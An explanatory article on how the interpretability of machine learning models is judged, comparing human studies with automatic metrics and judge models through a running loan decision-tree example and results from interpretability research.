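# Judging whether machine learning models are interpretable: human assessment, automatic assessment and the detection of violations

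## What it means to test a model for interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a machine learning model works or why it gave a particular output. A machine learning model is a program whose rules come from data rather than from a programmer. For example, a bank can run a learning algorithm on the records of past borrowers to get a model that predicts whether new applicants are likely to repay. Some models are small enough to fit on an index card. Others consist of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why one applicant got a loan and another did not.

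Not every model needs to be interpretable. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give sorting mail by postal code as an example where nobody needs reasons, either because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works. They argue that interpretability is needed when people cannot fully specify what they want. For example, a bank may want its loan model to be fair but be unable to list every way it could be unfair. An explanation gives someone the chance to notice a fault that was not on the list.

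Researchers test whether a model is interpretable either by asking people whether they understand it or by computing a quantity automatically and using it in place of people's judgement. Much of the difficulty is knowing when this substitution is justified.

### A loan model with three questions

A decision tree is a model that consists of questions, where each answer leads either to another question or to a decision. Suppose a bank uses this one:

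- Everyone starts with the same question: do the applicant's debts exceed 40 percent of yearly income?
- If they do not, the next question is whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. Yes means refusal, no means approval.
- If they do, the next question is whether the applicant has held the same job for at least five years. Yes means approval, no means refusal.

Ana applies. Her debts come to 55 percent of her income, she has been in her job for two years, and she missed a payment last spring. The tree outputs a refusal.

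An explanation is anything that someone offers a person as an account of a model or its output. A drawing of the whole decision tree would count, as would a sentence in a letter to Ana. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, which is an understanding of the model's mechanism, from post-hoc explanation, which may be informative without showing how the model works. The drawing gives transparency, while the letter is a post-hoc explanation.

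Now suppose the letter reads: "We refused your application because you missed a payment." This explanation is wrong, but Ana will probably believe it, because she did miss a payment and banks do care about that. Her debts put her on the branch where the second question concerns her job, so her payment record played no part. If she spends a year paying on time and applies again with the same debts, the tree will return another refusal.

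Ana's letter is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They think this combination may be the worst one possible. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasons.

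Because the tree has only three questions, anyone can check the letter by following Ana's path through it. A large network has no such path to follow. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, researchers can test faithfulness for language models only indirectly. These tests rest on different assumptions, their results vary by task and model, and their validity is still an open problem.

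The last term, simulatability, is how well a reader can predict the model's output from the model itself or from an explanation. In Lipton's strict version, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton noticed that a decision tree can be much larger than the path any one input takes through it. A full tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but each applicant's result depends on only ten of them. A reader could work out Ana's result in a minute or two without understanding the whole tree. Lipton therefore denied that trees are interpretable by nature, since a deep one could be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Limiting depth remains a common remedy, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses it to keep its decision trees simulatable.

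Researchers do not agree on how to measure simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used the share of multiple-choice questions about a formula's output that people answered correctly, while earlier researchers measured how far people's estimates were from the true output. The same person could score well on one measure and poorly on the other.

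### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by who takes part and how close the task is to real use.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's most demanding level is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do the real task. For the loan tree, an experimenter might give loan officers actual applications, some with the tree's explanation and some without, and count how many bad decisions they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested a similar test, a collection of loan-discrimination cases in which a system's output has to help a lawyer. They also wanted a human baseline. If officers catch more errors with a colleague's note than with the tree's explanation, the explanation needs improvement.

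This level directly tests what the system is for, so they regarded success at it as strong evidence. But success shows only that the explanations are useful, and they may still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the output when the highlighting looks sensible and distrust it otherwise, so their decisions improve even though none of the highlighted reasons is true. A loan officer could benefit from false explanations in the same way.

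Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can replace experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim list three possible experiments, which would measure different things in Ana's case. In a binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. They might well pick the false letter about the missed payment, since the choice depends on plausibility. In forward simulation, participants get the tree and Ana's details and must predict the tree's output, whether or not she would have repaid. In counterfactual simulation, they must find what would have to change for Ana to get the loan. This is harder, because someone could pass the forward test by tracing one path and still not find the change. The only single change that works is a longer time in her job. Cutting her debts to 35 percent of income would move her to the other branch, where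 her missed payment leads to refusal.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a proxy metric instead of people. For a decision tree, the standard example is depth. Ana's tree, with a depth of two, would score better than a tree of depth six. In *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, Molnar adds the sensible condition that the shorter tree must not lose much predictive performance.

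Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies such as tree depth most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question. They also allowed them for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. The first condition matters a great deal because depth doesn't capture everything that makes a tree easy to understand. A tree of depth two keeps that depth if "missed a payment in the past year" is replaced with "variable 17 above 0.4", which is harder to understand. Only experiments with people reading small models can settle whether shallower trees are easier for them.

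Researchers often check whether a proxy follows people's judgement by computing a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two scores order the same items. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If readers rated twenty decision trees for loans on clarity and always rated the shallower tree higher, the rank correlation between shallowness and clarity would be 1, even if they found all twenty trees hard to follow.

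### Why accuracy has an oracle and interpretability does not

In software testing, a test oracle is the rule or source that determines whether a test result is right or wrong. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to decide whether the behaviour is correct.

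For accuracy, the oracle is a set of labels, the known correct answers. The bank runs 1,000 past borrowers through the tree and compares each output with what the borrower went on to do. If the two match in 870 cases, the accuracy is 0.87, which passes if the bank requires 0.85. Labels can be expensive to collect, and a bank learns about repayment only from the people it lent to, but once the labels exist, the comparison requires no human judgment.

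The bank's records don't show how much Ana should understand. More generally, Molnar writes that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations, and that researchers can produce something resembling it only with simulated data. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that what a person needs from an explanation depends on their expertise and available time, so an explanation that suits a loan officer may not suit Ana.

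Interpretability lacks an oracle because it has no checkable condition, not because people disagree about what it means. People disagree about fairness too. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of methods for testing machine learning systems, found no consensus on its definition, yet a tester can check each rival definition. Demographic parity, for example, requires the same approval rate in two groups. The bank computes both rates, and if they differ, the tree violates that definition. Zhang and colleagues therefore treated fairness definitions as usable oracles, but they reported that a mathematical definition of interpretability "remains elusive". People could agree on a checkable condition for a particular purpose without settling what interpretability means.

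Testers have partial substitutes, such as the metamorphic relation, a known link between changes in the input and changes in the output. Zhang and colleagues use the sine function as an example. Since sin(x) equals sin(π − x), a program that gives different values for the two contains an error, and the tester can detect it without knowing the correct value of either. A similar check works on Ana's letter. A second applicant who matches her in everything except the missed payment follows the same path through the tree, so both should receive the same reasons. If only Ana's letter mentions payments, something is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that such checks are better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it, because a proof would have to cover a very large number of cases, perhaps every possible input.

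Testers can use another substitute when the explanation is itself a model. Suppose the bank decides with a large neural network and hands out the tree as a simplified account of it. The tester can then compute fidelity, the share of applicants for whom the tree and the network give the same output, using the network's outputs as the oracle. High fidelity doesn't establish that the tree and the network reach their outputs for the same reasons. The network might base the same decisions on applicants' postal codes, in which case the tree, which uses debts and jobs, would be a false account of the network's reasoning. Inferring shared reasoning from shared outputs requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.

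### The position in 2019

Zhang and colleagues collected 144 papers on machine learning testing up to mid-2019. About 39 percent were on testing correctness, 27 percent on robustness and security, and 12 percent on fairness. Fewer than six were on testing interpretability. Zhang and colleagues call manual assessment by people the "primary approach" to assessing interpretability empirically.

For their survey, Zhang and colleagues searched for the name of each property paired with "test" or "bug". They also followed citations and wrote to researchers, but they could easily have missed work that used different terms. Some such work did exist, and a year after the survey Jacovi and Goldberg cited a number of computed checks on faithfulness from 2019 and before. The low count therefore shows that software testers had barely taken up interpretability, not that nobody was measuring it.

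Studies with people were uncommon, even if they were the "primary approach". In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched a much larger literature and found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people were involved in an evaluation, and 128 of those, 0.7 percent of the total, had run some form of human study. Both findings can be true if most papers in the field never tested their explanations on anyone.

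Under the heading of automatic assessment, the 2019 survey lists three pieces of work, and none of them amounts to a test that a model could pass or fail for interpretability:

- Cheng and colleagues covered up the surroundings of an object in an image to measure whether a model had learned the object itself. This gives information about what the model relies on. It leaves out the reader, and a score by itself does not settle how much reliance on the background is too much.
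- Molnar proposed going by the type of model, with linear regression, logistic regression and decision trees among the interpretable ones. By this standard Ana's tree passes, and so does the tree with 1,023 questions.
- Zhou and colleagues used patterns of metamorphic relations to help end users understand systems such as Google Maps and face recognition software. On the loan tree, a user might raise the debt figure step by step and watch where the decision changes. The user learns something, but whether it is enough remains the user's own judgement.

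Zhang and colleagues end their survey with research opportunities, among them the automatic assessment of interpretability and the detection of interpretability violations. They did not define the second term.

### What would count as a violation

Their definition of a bug supplies most of what is needed. A machine learning bug, for Zhang and colleagues, is any imperfection that causes a mismatch between existing and required conditions. By analogy, an interpretability violation is a failure to meet an interpretability requirement, that is, a stated condition on how understandable a model must be, to whom and for what purpose. Without such a condition, "this tree is hard to read" is only a complaint. The bank might require that a refused applicant with no training can learn from the letter every condition that produced the refusal. Ana's letter could then fail in three ways:

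- **Unreadable.** The letter reads "x1 > 0.40, x7 < 5". Both conditions are true and nothing is missing, and the engineer who built the tree would understand it. Ana does not.
- **Unfaithful.** The letter blames the missed payment, which the tree did not use in her case.
- **Incomplete.** The letter reads "Your debts exceed 40 percent of your income." That is true and it did matter, but an applicant with the same debts and six years in one job gets the loan.

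These failures call for different evidence. To detect the first, the tester needs a reader, or a stand-in that earlier work has validated against readers. In the other two, the explanation doesn't match the model, and a tester can look for this by changing the input. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures for doing so. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's output changes when the tester removes the inputs that the explanation ranks as important. Ana is still refused without her payment record, so the unfaithful letter does badly. Sufficiency is how far those inputs alone produce the output. The debt figure alone doesn't decide Ana's result, so the incomplete letter does badly on this measure.

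A three-question tree is an easy case, because one sentence can fully explain its decision to Ana. An explanation of a large network is an approximation and must lose information, so Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who looks for a counterexample will always find one. They prefer to grade faithfulness by degree, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input. A workable requirement for such a network therefore has to state how much an explanation may omit, and on which inputs. It also has to set the limits on omission and difficulty together. *Interpretability evaluation*, Ward's guidance from a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, lists a trade-off between how faithful explanations are and how easy they are to understand. For example, a bank that adds conditions to complete its letter may end up with one that its applicants cannot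 read.

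## Why people have been the judges

The first argument for human judgement is that understanding depends on the reader. The bank's engineer can read a letter written in variable codes, but Ana can't. A metric computed only from the letter gives it a single score, which can't be right for both of them.

Readers also want different things. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that a regulator who asks why one person was denied a loan may need something other than what a data scientist needs to debug the model. For Ana's refusal, the regulator needs the path her application took, while the data scientist needs the other branches too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call interpretability a latent property, meaning one that nobody can set or measure directly. A designer can change things that may affect it, such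 as the number of inputs, and an experimenter can measure what people then manage to do. They conclude that users' behaviour, rather than the modeller's intuition, should define what is interpretable.

A proxy metric therefore needs evidence that it tracks what readers can do, and intuition is a poor substitute except in extreme cases. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, find it hard to imagine that a tree with 5,000 nodes could be as interpretable as one with five. They add that it is unclear whether a designer should first reduce the number of nodes or the average length of a path. For example, a bank might have to choose between a single chain of ten questions, where some applicants face all ten, and a balanced tree that has fifteen questions but where each applicant faces only four.

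Some researchers define interpretability without a reader. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) measures it by how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model, such as which smallest change to the input would alter the output. By this standard, an ensemble (a group of models with a combined output) is already intractable with two linear models, unless the number of inputs stays small. This measure is precise and needs no participants, but it describes how the computation grows with the size of the model. It doesn't show whether a loan officer can follow two small formulas, and its result is the same for Ana as for the engineer.

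### Simulating small models by hand

Researchers usually call decision trees and linear models interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable. Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested this belief in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) with 1,000 people recruited online. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full effort.

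Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. A logistic regression is a linear model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. A neural network repeats similar arithmetic in layers. Participants saw the tree as a diagram and the other two models as worksheets with blanks to fill in. The data were artificial and the inputs had names like "a" and "b", so outside knowledge did not help.

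In the simulation task, participants ran the model on a given input and answered yes or no. In the "what if" task, the researchers changed one input and asked for the new answer. Participants could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. Guessing would give 50 percent correct answers on either task. The table shows how many of the 930 participants answered correctly.

| Model | Simulation | "What if" | Both tasks |
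|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

The order fits the common belief, and on the "what if" task the result for networks was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But the scores for the supposedly interpretable models were low. Almost a quarter of participants got the tree wrong, and more than a third got the logistic regression wrong. Some correct answers were probably lucky guesses. If everyone who couldn't do the simulation task guessed, and half of them guessed right, only about 54 percent could trace the tree and 27 percent could work through the logistic regression.

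### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also tried a proxy metric, the number of operations a computer performs to run the model on one input. At each question in a decision tree, the computer fetches a value, checks whether it has reached a final decision, and makes a comparison to choose a branch. In their example, an input that passes through five questions takes 17 operations and one that passes through ten takes 32. Both figures fit the formula 3*d* + 2, where *d* is the number of questions on the path.

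Ana's path has two questions, so the formula gives eight operations:

- **Debts:** fetch her debt figure, check that this is a question and not a decision, and compare 55 percent with 40 percent (three operations).
- **Job:** fetch her time in the job, make the same check, and compare two years with five (three operations).
- **Refusal:** check that this is a decision, and read it (two operations).

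Now suppose the bank uses a logistic regression instead:

total = 4 − 0.1 × (debts as a percentage of income) − 1 × (missed payments) + 0.5 × (years in job)

Ana's total is 4 − 5.5 − 1 + 1 = −1.5. The worksheet in the study converts a total *t* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−*t*)), which gives Ana about 0.18. The bank approves applicants above 0.5, so it refuses her. The whole calculation takes 14 operations: three fetches, three multiplications, three additions or subtractions, four operations for the conversion, and one comparison. The number depends on what one counts as an operation (fetching the weights would add more), but reaching the same refusal takes more work with the formula than with the tree.

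A reader who knows some mathematics can stop at −1.5 without converting it to a probability, because the probability is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero. Another reader will need a calculator to raise 2.7 to the power of 1.5, yet the metric's count is the same for both.

In the experiment, people took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell as the count rose for decision trees, but Slack and colleagues found no clear trend for logistic regressions or networks, perhaps because they tested a narrower range of counts for these models. The counts for logistic regressions and networks also didn't overlap, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the count from that of the model type. The evidence therefore supports using the operation count to compare one tree with another, but not to compare a tree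 with a formula.

This gives some support to the common practice of limiting tree depth, since depth sets the longest path. It gives less support to judging a model by its type. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* treats some models without a compact formula as transparent because their mathematics is clear, including models that predict from the most similar past cases. Logistic regression also has clear mathematics, but many participants still got it wrong even with a worksheet.

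### Which complexity slows readers down

An operation count treats every step as equally hard. Lage and colleagues tested whether people find them equally hard, using lists of if–then rules that supposedly came from a machine learning system. The rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, again so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given one fitted the rules, or worked out whether changing one input would make a difference. Of the 900 people recruited, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis.

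The researchers varied how long the rules were, how often the same condition appeared, and how many new concepts there were. A new concept is a combination of conditions that the reader has to handle as a unit. For example, the bank might define "financially stretched" as having high debts or a missed payment, and then use that phrase in its rules.

New concepts slowed people down the most, by around 20 seconds over the range tested, compared with around 10 seconds for extra length. Repeating conditions had no statistically significant effect. People were roughly 8 to 13 seconds faster when a rule spelled out a concept than when it used a named one, the opposite of what Lage and colleagues had expected. A bank that shortened its rules by introducing the term "financially stretched" could therefore make them slower to use, even though they would score better on a metric based on the length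 of each rule.

Complexity had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had excluded those who failed the practice questions, so the results are mostly about how fast capable readers work. But the pattern was similar for meals and medicines and across the three tasks, which somewhat weakens the case for always asking people. If new concepts slow most readers in most settings, a designer could use the number of new concepts as a proxy without running a new experiment each time. However, the participants were mostly North Americans with at least some higher education, so it is still an assumption that the pattern holds for most readers.

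### When a complicated model is easier to predict

People sometimes predict a model's output well even though they could never calculate it. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Each participant saw posts ranked by one algorithm, with no description of how it worked. After practicing with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

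Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict a ranking only when the idea behind it met three conditions: it comes easily to mind, it forms a single concept, and the person and the algorithm apply it in the same way. People were right 85 percent of the time when all three held and 54 percent of the time otherwise, where guessing would give 50 percent. One of the predictable algorithms used a large language model, with billions of parameters, to rate the quality of the writing. One of the unpredictable ones ranked posts by the share of commas in their punctuation. Judging the two by the number of operations they perform would make the comma algorithm seem the easier one to predict.

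This doesn't refute the operation count for Slack and colleagues' task, because their participants had the whole calculation in front of them, while Popowski and colleagues' participants had to infer the rule from examples. Anyone told about the commas could apply the rule perfectly, whereas nobody could run the language model by hand. The third condition also comes close to restating the result, since a person who applies an idea exactly as the algorithm does will predict its output correctly. Still, the experiment shows that familiarity matters a great deal, and it varies from person to person. Popowski and colleagues' example is an algorithm that selects content allowed under American hate speech law, which may be a single concept for a legal specialist but not for anyone else.

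### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

A person who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when the model is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied this in four experiments, involving 3,800 people in total, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The researchers showed some participants a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others a model with eight. They also showed some participants the model's weights and gave others a black box, with the workings hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

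The first experiment split 1,250 people between these four versions and a group with no model. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-input model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those with a black box.

Better prediction didn't lead to better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, people followed the clear two-input model no more closely than the eight-input black box, although they would have done better on average by copying the model.

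The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. It returned in the fourth, but not for participants who saw a message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. If they are right, the harm comes from how people encounter a transparent model, and a warning may be enough to prevent it.

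These results are strong evidence for testing models on people, since choosing a model by a metric based on size and visibility would have given the right one for prediction but the wrong one for catching the mistake. The choice of human test also matters, because the same model did well on one and badly on another. A bank therefore has to decide whether its officers need to predict the tree's decisions or catch its bad refusals. The experiments covered only lay participants and linear models of apartment prices, so trained loan officers might behave differently.

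### Asking people and testing them

Asking people whether they understand a model is quicker than testing whether they do. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated their understanding of visual explanations with and without added text from a language model. The text raised their ratings of both understanding and trust, so people felt they understood more. People might feel the same about a false explanation, as Ana might about the letter that falsely blames her missed payment.

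Other researchers measure both. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of group recommendations, measures objective understanding with six questions that have correct answers, and subjective understanding with two statements that participants rate. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people had to infer which action a decision tree would choose in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and then rated their trust in the tree.

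People's ratings of how well they understand a model can differ sharply from how well they predict its decisions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict the decisions of a simulated AI from charts with highlighted regions, some deliberately misplaced. In the two groups with the least accurate highlighting, people predicted 54 and 53 percent of decisions correctly, barely better than guessing, yet 40 and 37 percent of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Averaged over all groups, the rank correlation between people's ratings and their accuracy was at most 0.24.

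Felt understanding is sometimes informative. When the highlighting was fully correct, Baer and colleagues found correlations of 0.28 to 0.43. Lage and colleagues found that people rated explanations as harder when they took longer to use, although paid online workers may prefer tasks they can finish quickly. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports a small study of 25 people, who did better with the proposed type of model, found it easier and felt more confident. But if ratings are informative mainly when the explanation is correct, as in Baer and colleagues' experiment, they are a poor way to find out whether it is correct.

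Prediction tests have their own weakness, because people can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Among Baer and colleagues' participants with fully correct highlighting, 23 predicted at least 80 percent of decisions. Only 12 could name the rule, while nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have understood more than they could put into words. In Popowski and colleagues' study, many people thought the algorithm that ranked posts by likes also used retweets or views. They still predicted it well because popular posts tend to have plenty of all three.

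A loan officer who wrongly believes that the tree refuses everyone with a missed payment would still predict Ana's refusal correctly. The test can expose the error only if it includes an applicant for whom the officer's prediction would differ from the tree's decision, such as someone with Ana's debts and two years in the job but a clean payment record.

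## The case for automatic assessment

Experiments with people cost money, take time and have to be repeated whenever the model changes, and the people in them make mistakes. These are all reasons to use a computed score instead, or a judge model, which is an AI model that does the assessment in a person's place. The case is stronger for a large network than for Ana's tree, which a bank can show to a few hundred people. The network has far more parts to explain, and researchers want to know what each unit (a single neuron, channel or learned feature) responds to.

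### What human ratings cost

Researchers often explain a unit in an image network with a short phrase such as "lizard", meaning that the unit is active when the image contains a lizard. To check the phrase, they usually pay online raters to look at the images that activate the unit most strongly and say whether it fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object that this leaves most of the unit's behaviour unchecked. For example, a unit that responds only to green lizards would pass as a lizard unit, because all its strongest images show lizards. They score an explanation by a correlation over the whole set of images instead:

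ρ = average over all images of ((a − μ_a) / σ_a) × ((c − μ_c) / σ_c)

Here *a* is the unit's activation on an image, *c* is 1 if the image contains a lizard and 0 if it doesn't, and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of *a* and *c*. The green-lizard unit would score lower because it stays inactive on brown lizards.

A computer can calculate the activations, but people have to label the images. At $0.004 per judgement, having three raters label 50,000 images costs $600 for a single explanation, or $600,000 for 1,000 explanations. Labelling a random sample is cheaper but works badly for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images show lizards, a random sample of 90 will contain no lizard about 91 percent of the time, which makes it impossible to calculate a correlation between the labels and the activations.

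Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which shows raters the most informative images more often and then corrects for the uneven sampling. These are the images that contribute most to the average above, and they typically contain the concept and activate the unit strongly. Nobody knows which images contain the concept before the study, so the researchers make a first estimate with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. The correction weights each image by *p*/*q*, where *p* is its chance of selection in a random sample and *q* is its chance under the new scheme, so an image that was 20 times as likely to appear counts for a twentieth as much. This method reached the same accuracy with about 30 times fewer images.

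Raters' mistakes are the other source of expense. In a small trial, raters were wrong about 13 percent of the time. With 50 lizards among 50,000 images, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 other images. More raters would help, but they cost more. The researchers instead use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the lizard is really there:

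P(lizard, given the ratings) = πL₁ / (πL₁ + (1 − π)L₀)

In this formula, π is the probability that the image contains a lizard before anyone rates it, and L₁ and L₀ are the probabilities of getting these ratings with and without a lizard. If two raters both say yes, L₁ is 0.87², or about 0.757, and L₀ is 0.13², or about 0.017. With π at 0.01, the probability of a lizard given the ratings is 0.31, so there is probably no lizard, although a majority vote would have counted one. If SigLIP's estimate puts π at 0.5, that probability rises to 0.98. Using SigLIP's estimates for π reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

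With both methods, the researchers evaluated 1,000 explanations for $720, using 90 images and two raters per explanation. They estimated that random sampling and the usual ways of combining ratings would have cost $108,000 for the same accuracy, or 150 times as much. The published version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), reports a smaller saving, of about 40-fold. It gives a rater error of about 23 percent and uses 180 images and three raters per explanation, so the cost is $2,160, compared with about $90,000 without the two methods.

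Many laboratories can afford $2.16 per explanation, which weakens the cost argument. Automation also costs money. Oikarinen and colleagues paid about $65 for an AI agent to write explanations for 100 units in one network, close to what their first study paid raters to check the same number. Human ratings may still be expensive where the concepts are technical, because online raters lack the knowledge to judge them and experts charge more.

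However, the cheap human study relies on SigLIP both to choose the images and to supply π. This could bias the results, particularly as the top-ranked explanation method had used SigLIP's labels. When the researchers used the same π for every image, all five methods' average scores fell on both networks tested, but the same method stayed first. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, SigLIP alone had only about 15 percent more error than the human study. For everyday image concepts, then, human raters are affordable but improve only a little on the automatic score.

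### Networks with millions of units

Assessing a million explanations at $2.16 each would cost more than $2 million and require 540 million judgements. Numbers like these are realistic for sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. The research group EleutherAI uses language models to score explanations of such features. The language model reads an explanation and a few texts, then picks the texts on which the feature should be active. EleutherAI chose this task partly because smaller, faster models can do it reliably.

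Whether scale makes automation necessary depends on what the explanations are for. Suppose 10 percent of a million explanations are wrong. People could check a random sample of 400 for under $1,000 and would typically estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. That is enough to compare two ways of writing explanations. But the sample would miss nearly all of the 100,000 wrong explanations, so an engineer who looked up a particular feature wouldn't know whether its explanation was wrong.

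An engineer in this position needs a score for every explanation, and only an automatic method can provide that at this scale. The scores are necessary because even the best method in *Beyond Top Activations* had an average correlation of only about 0.2. People can still check a sample of the automatic scores, so the engineer doesn't have to trust them blindly.

### Checking again after every change

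An automatic check can run after every change to a model, but an experiment with people is hard to repeat that often. Slack and colleagues needed 930 people to compare three models. If a bank retrains the decision tree it uses for loans every month, the results of an experiment on January's tree may not apply to February's.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, rely on this. They set up a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, to keep modifying a prediction model. After each change, the system measures how well the new version predicts and how easy it is to simulate. To measure simulatability, the language model GPT-4o reads a text description of the fitted model and answers questions about its behaviour. One description contains this equation:

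y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

A tester might ask GPT-4o what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The tester can run the model to get the correct answer, 5.97, so this test has an oracle, which interpretability usually lacks. The score is the share of questions that GPT-4o answers correctly.

Nine runs produced 467 new models, far more than anyone could test in separate human experiments. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.69 for interpretability, while TabPFN, a neural network and the best predictor among the existing models, scored 0.17. One of the new models scored 0.71 and predicted almost as well as TabPFN.

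Measuring a tree's depth gives the same result every time, but a language model can respond differently to the same material. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent analyse the same networks several times, and the quality of its results varied substantially. A bank that used a judge model would first have to score an unchanged tree repeatedly to see how much the scores varied. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether a lower score in February was due to a worse tree or just to variation between runs.

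### An interpretability illusion

People may describe a pattern correctly but misjudge how far it extends. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how easily this happens. BERT is a language model from 2018 whose last layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, one for each neuron. The researchers examined a neuron by reading the ten sentences that activated it most strongly.

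Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. But when the researchers tested the same model on Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events on particular dates, and in a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of bags and pockets.

Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were the ones that activated a neuron most strongly or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets from neurons and only 14 percent of the random sets, so most of the patterns were real. They also found patterns in 82 percent of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons. A clear pattern was therefore poor evidence that a neuron had a meaning of its own.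 The researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, and each collection of sentences covers only a narrow part of the language, so the most extreme sentences in any direction are likely to resemble one another. The annotators' habits also contributed. One recorded 23 patterns while examining 40 directions, and another recorded 40 patterns while examining 25 directions.

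This is good evidence against trusting a person who has read ten sentences from one source, but weaker evidence for automation, because a judge model given the same ten questions about songs would probably make the same mistake. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several collections, which people can do too.

Computation does make it easier to test widely. The researchers counted how often 915 common words appeared as each neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs. It did so in the same direction in all four collections for only about 1.6 percent. That is still far more than chance would produce, so BERT has some stable directions, but reading the top ten sentences is a bad way to find them.

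*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) proposes avoiding the illusion by using varied text and studying only neurons associated with predicting a particular next word. It notes that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest responses all came from one kind of text.

### Published analyses as an answer key

Human error also makes it harder to evaluate automatic methods. If the answer key consists of experts' explanations, an automatic method is penalized whenever it is right and the experts are wrong. Haklay and colleagues had this problem when they used six published analyses of circuits, which are sets of components in a network that together perform a task, as an answer key. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

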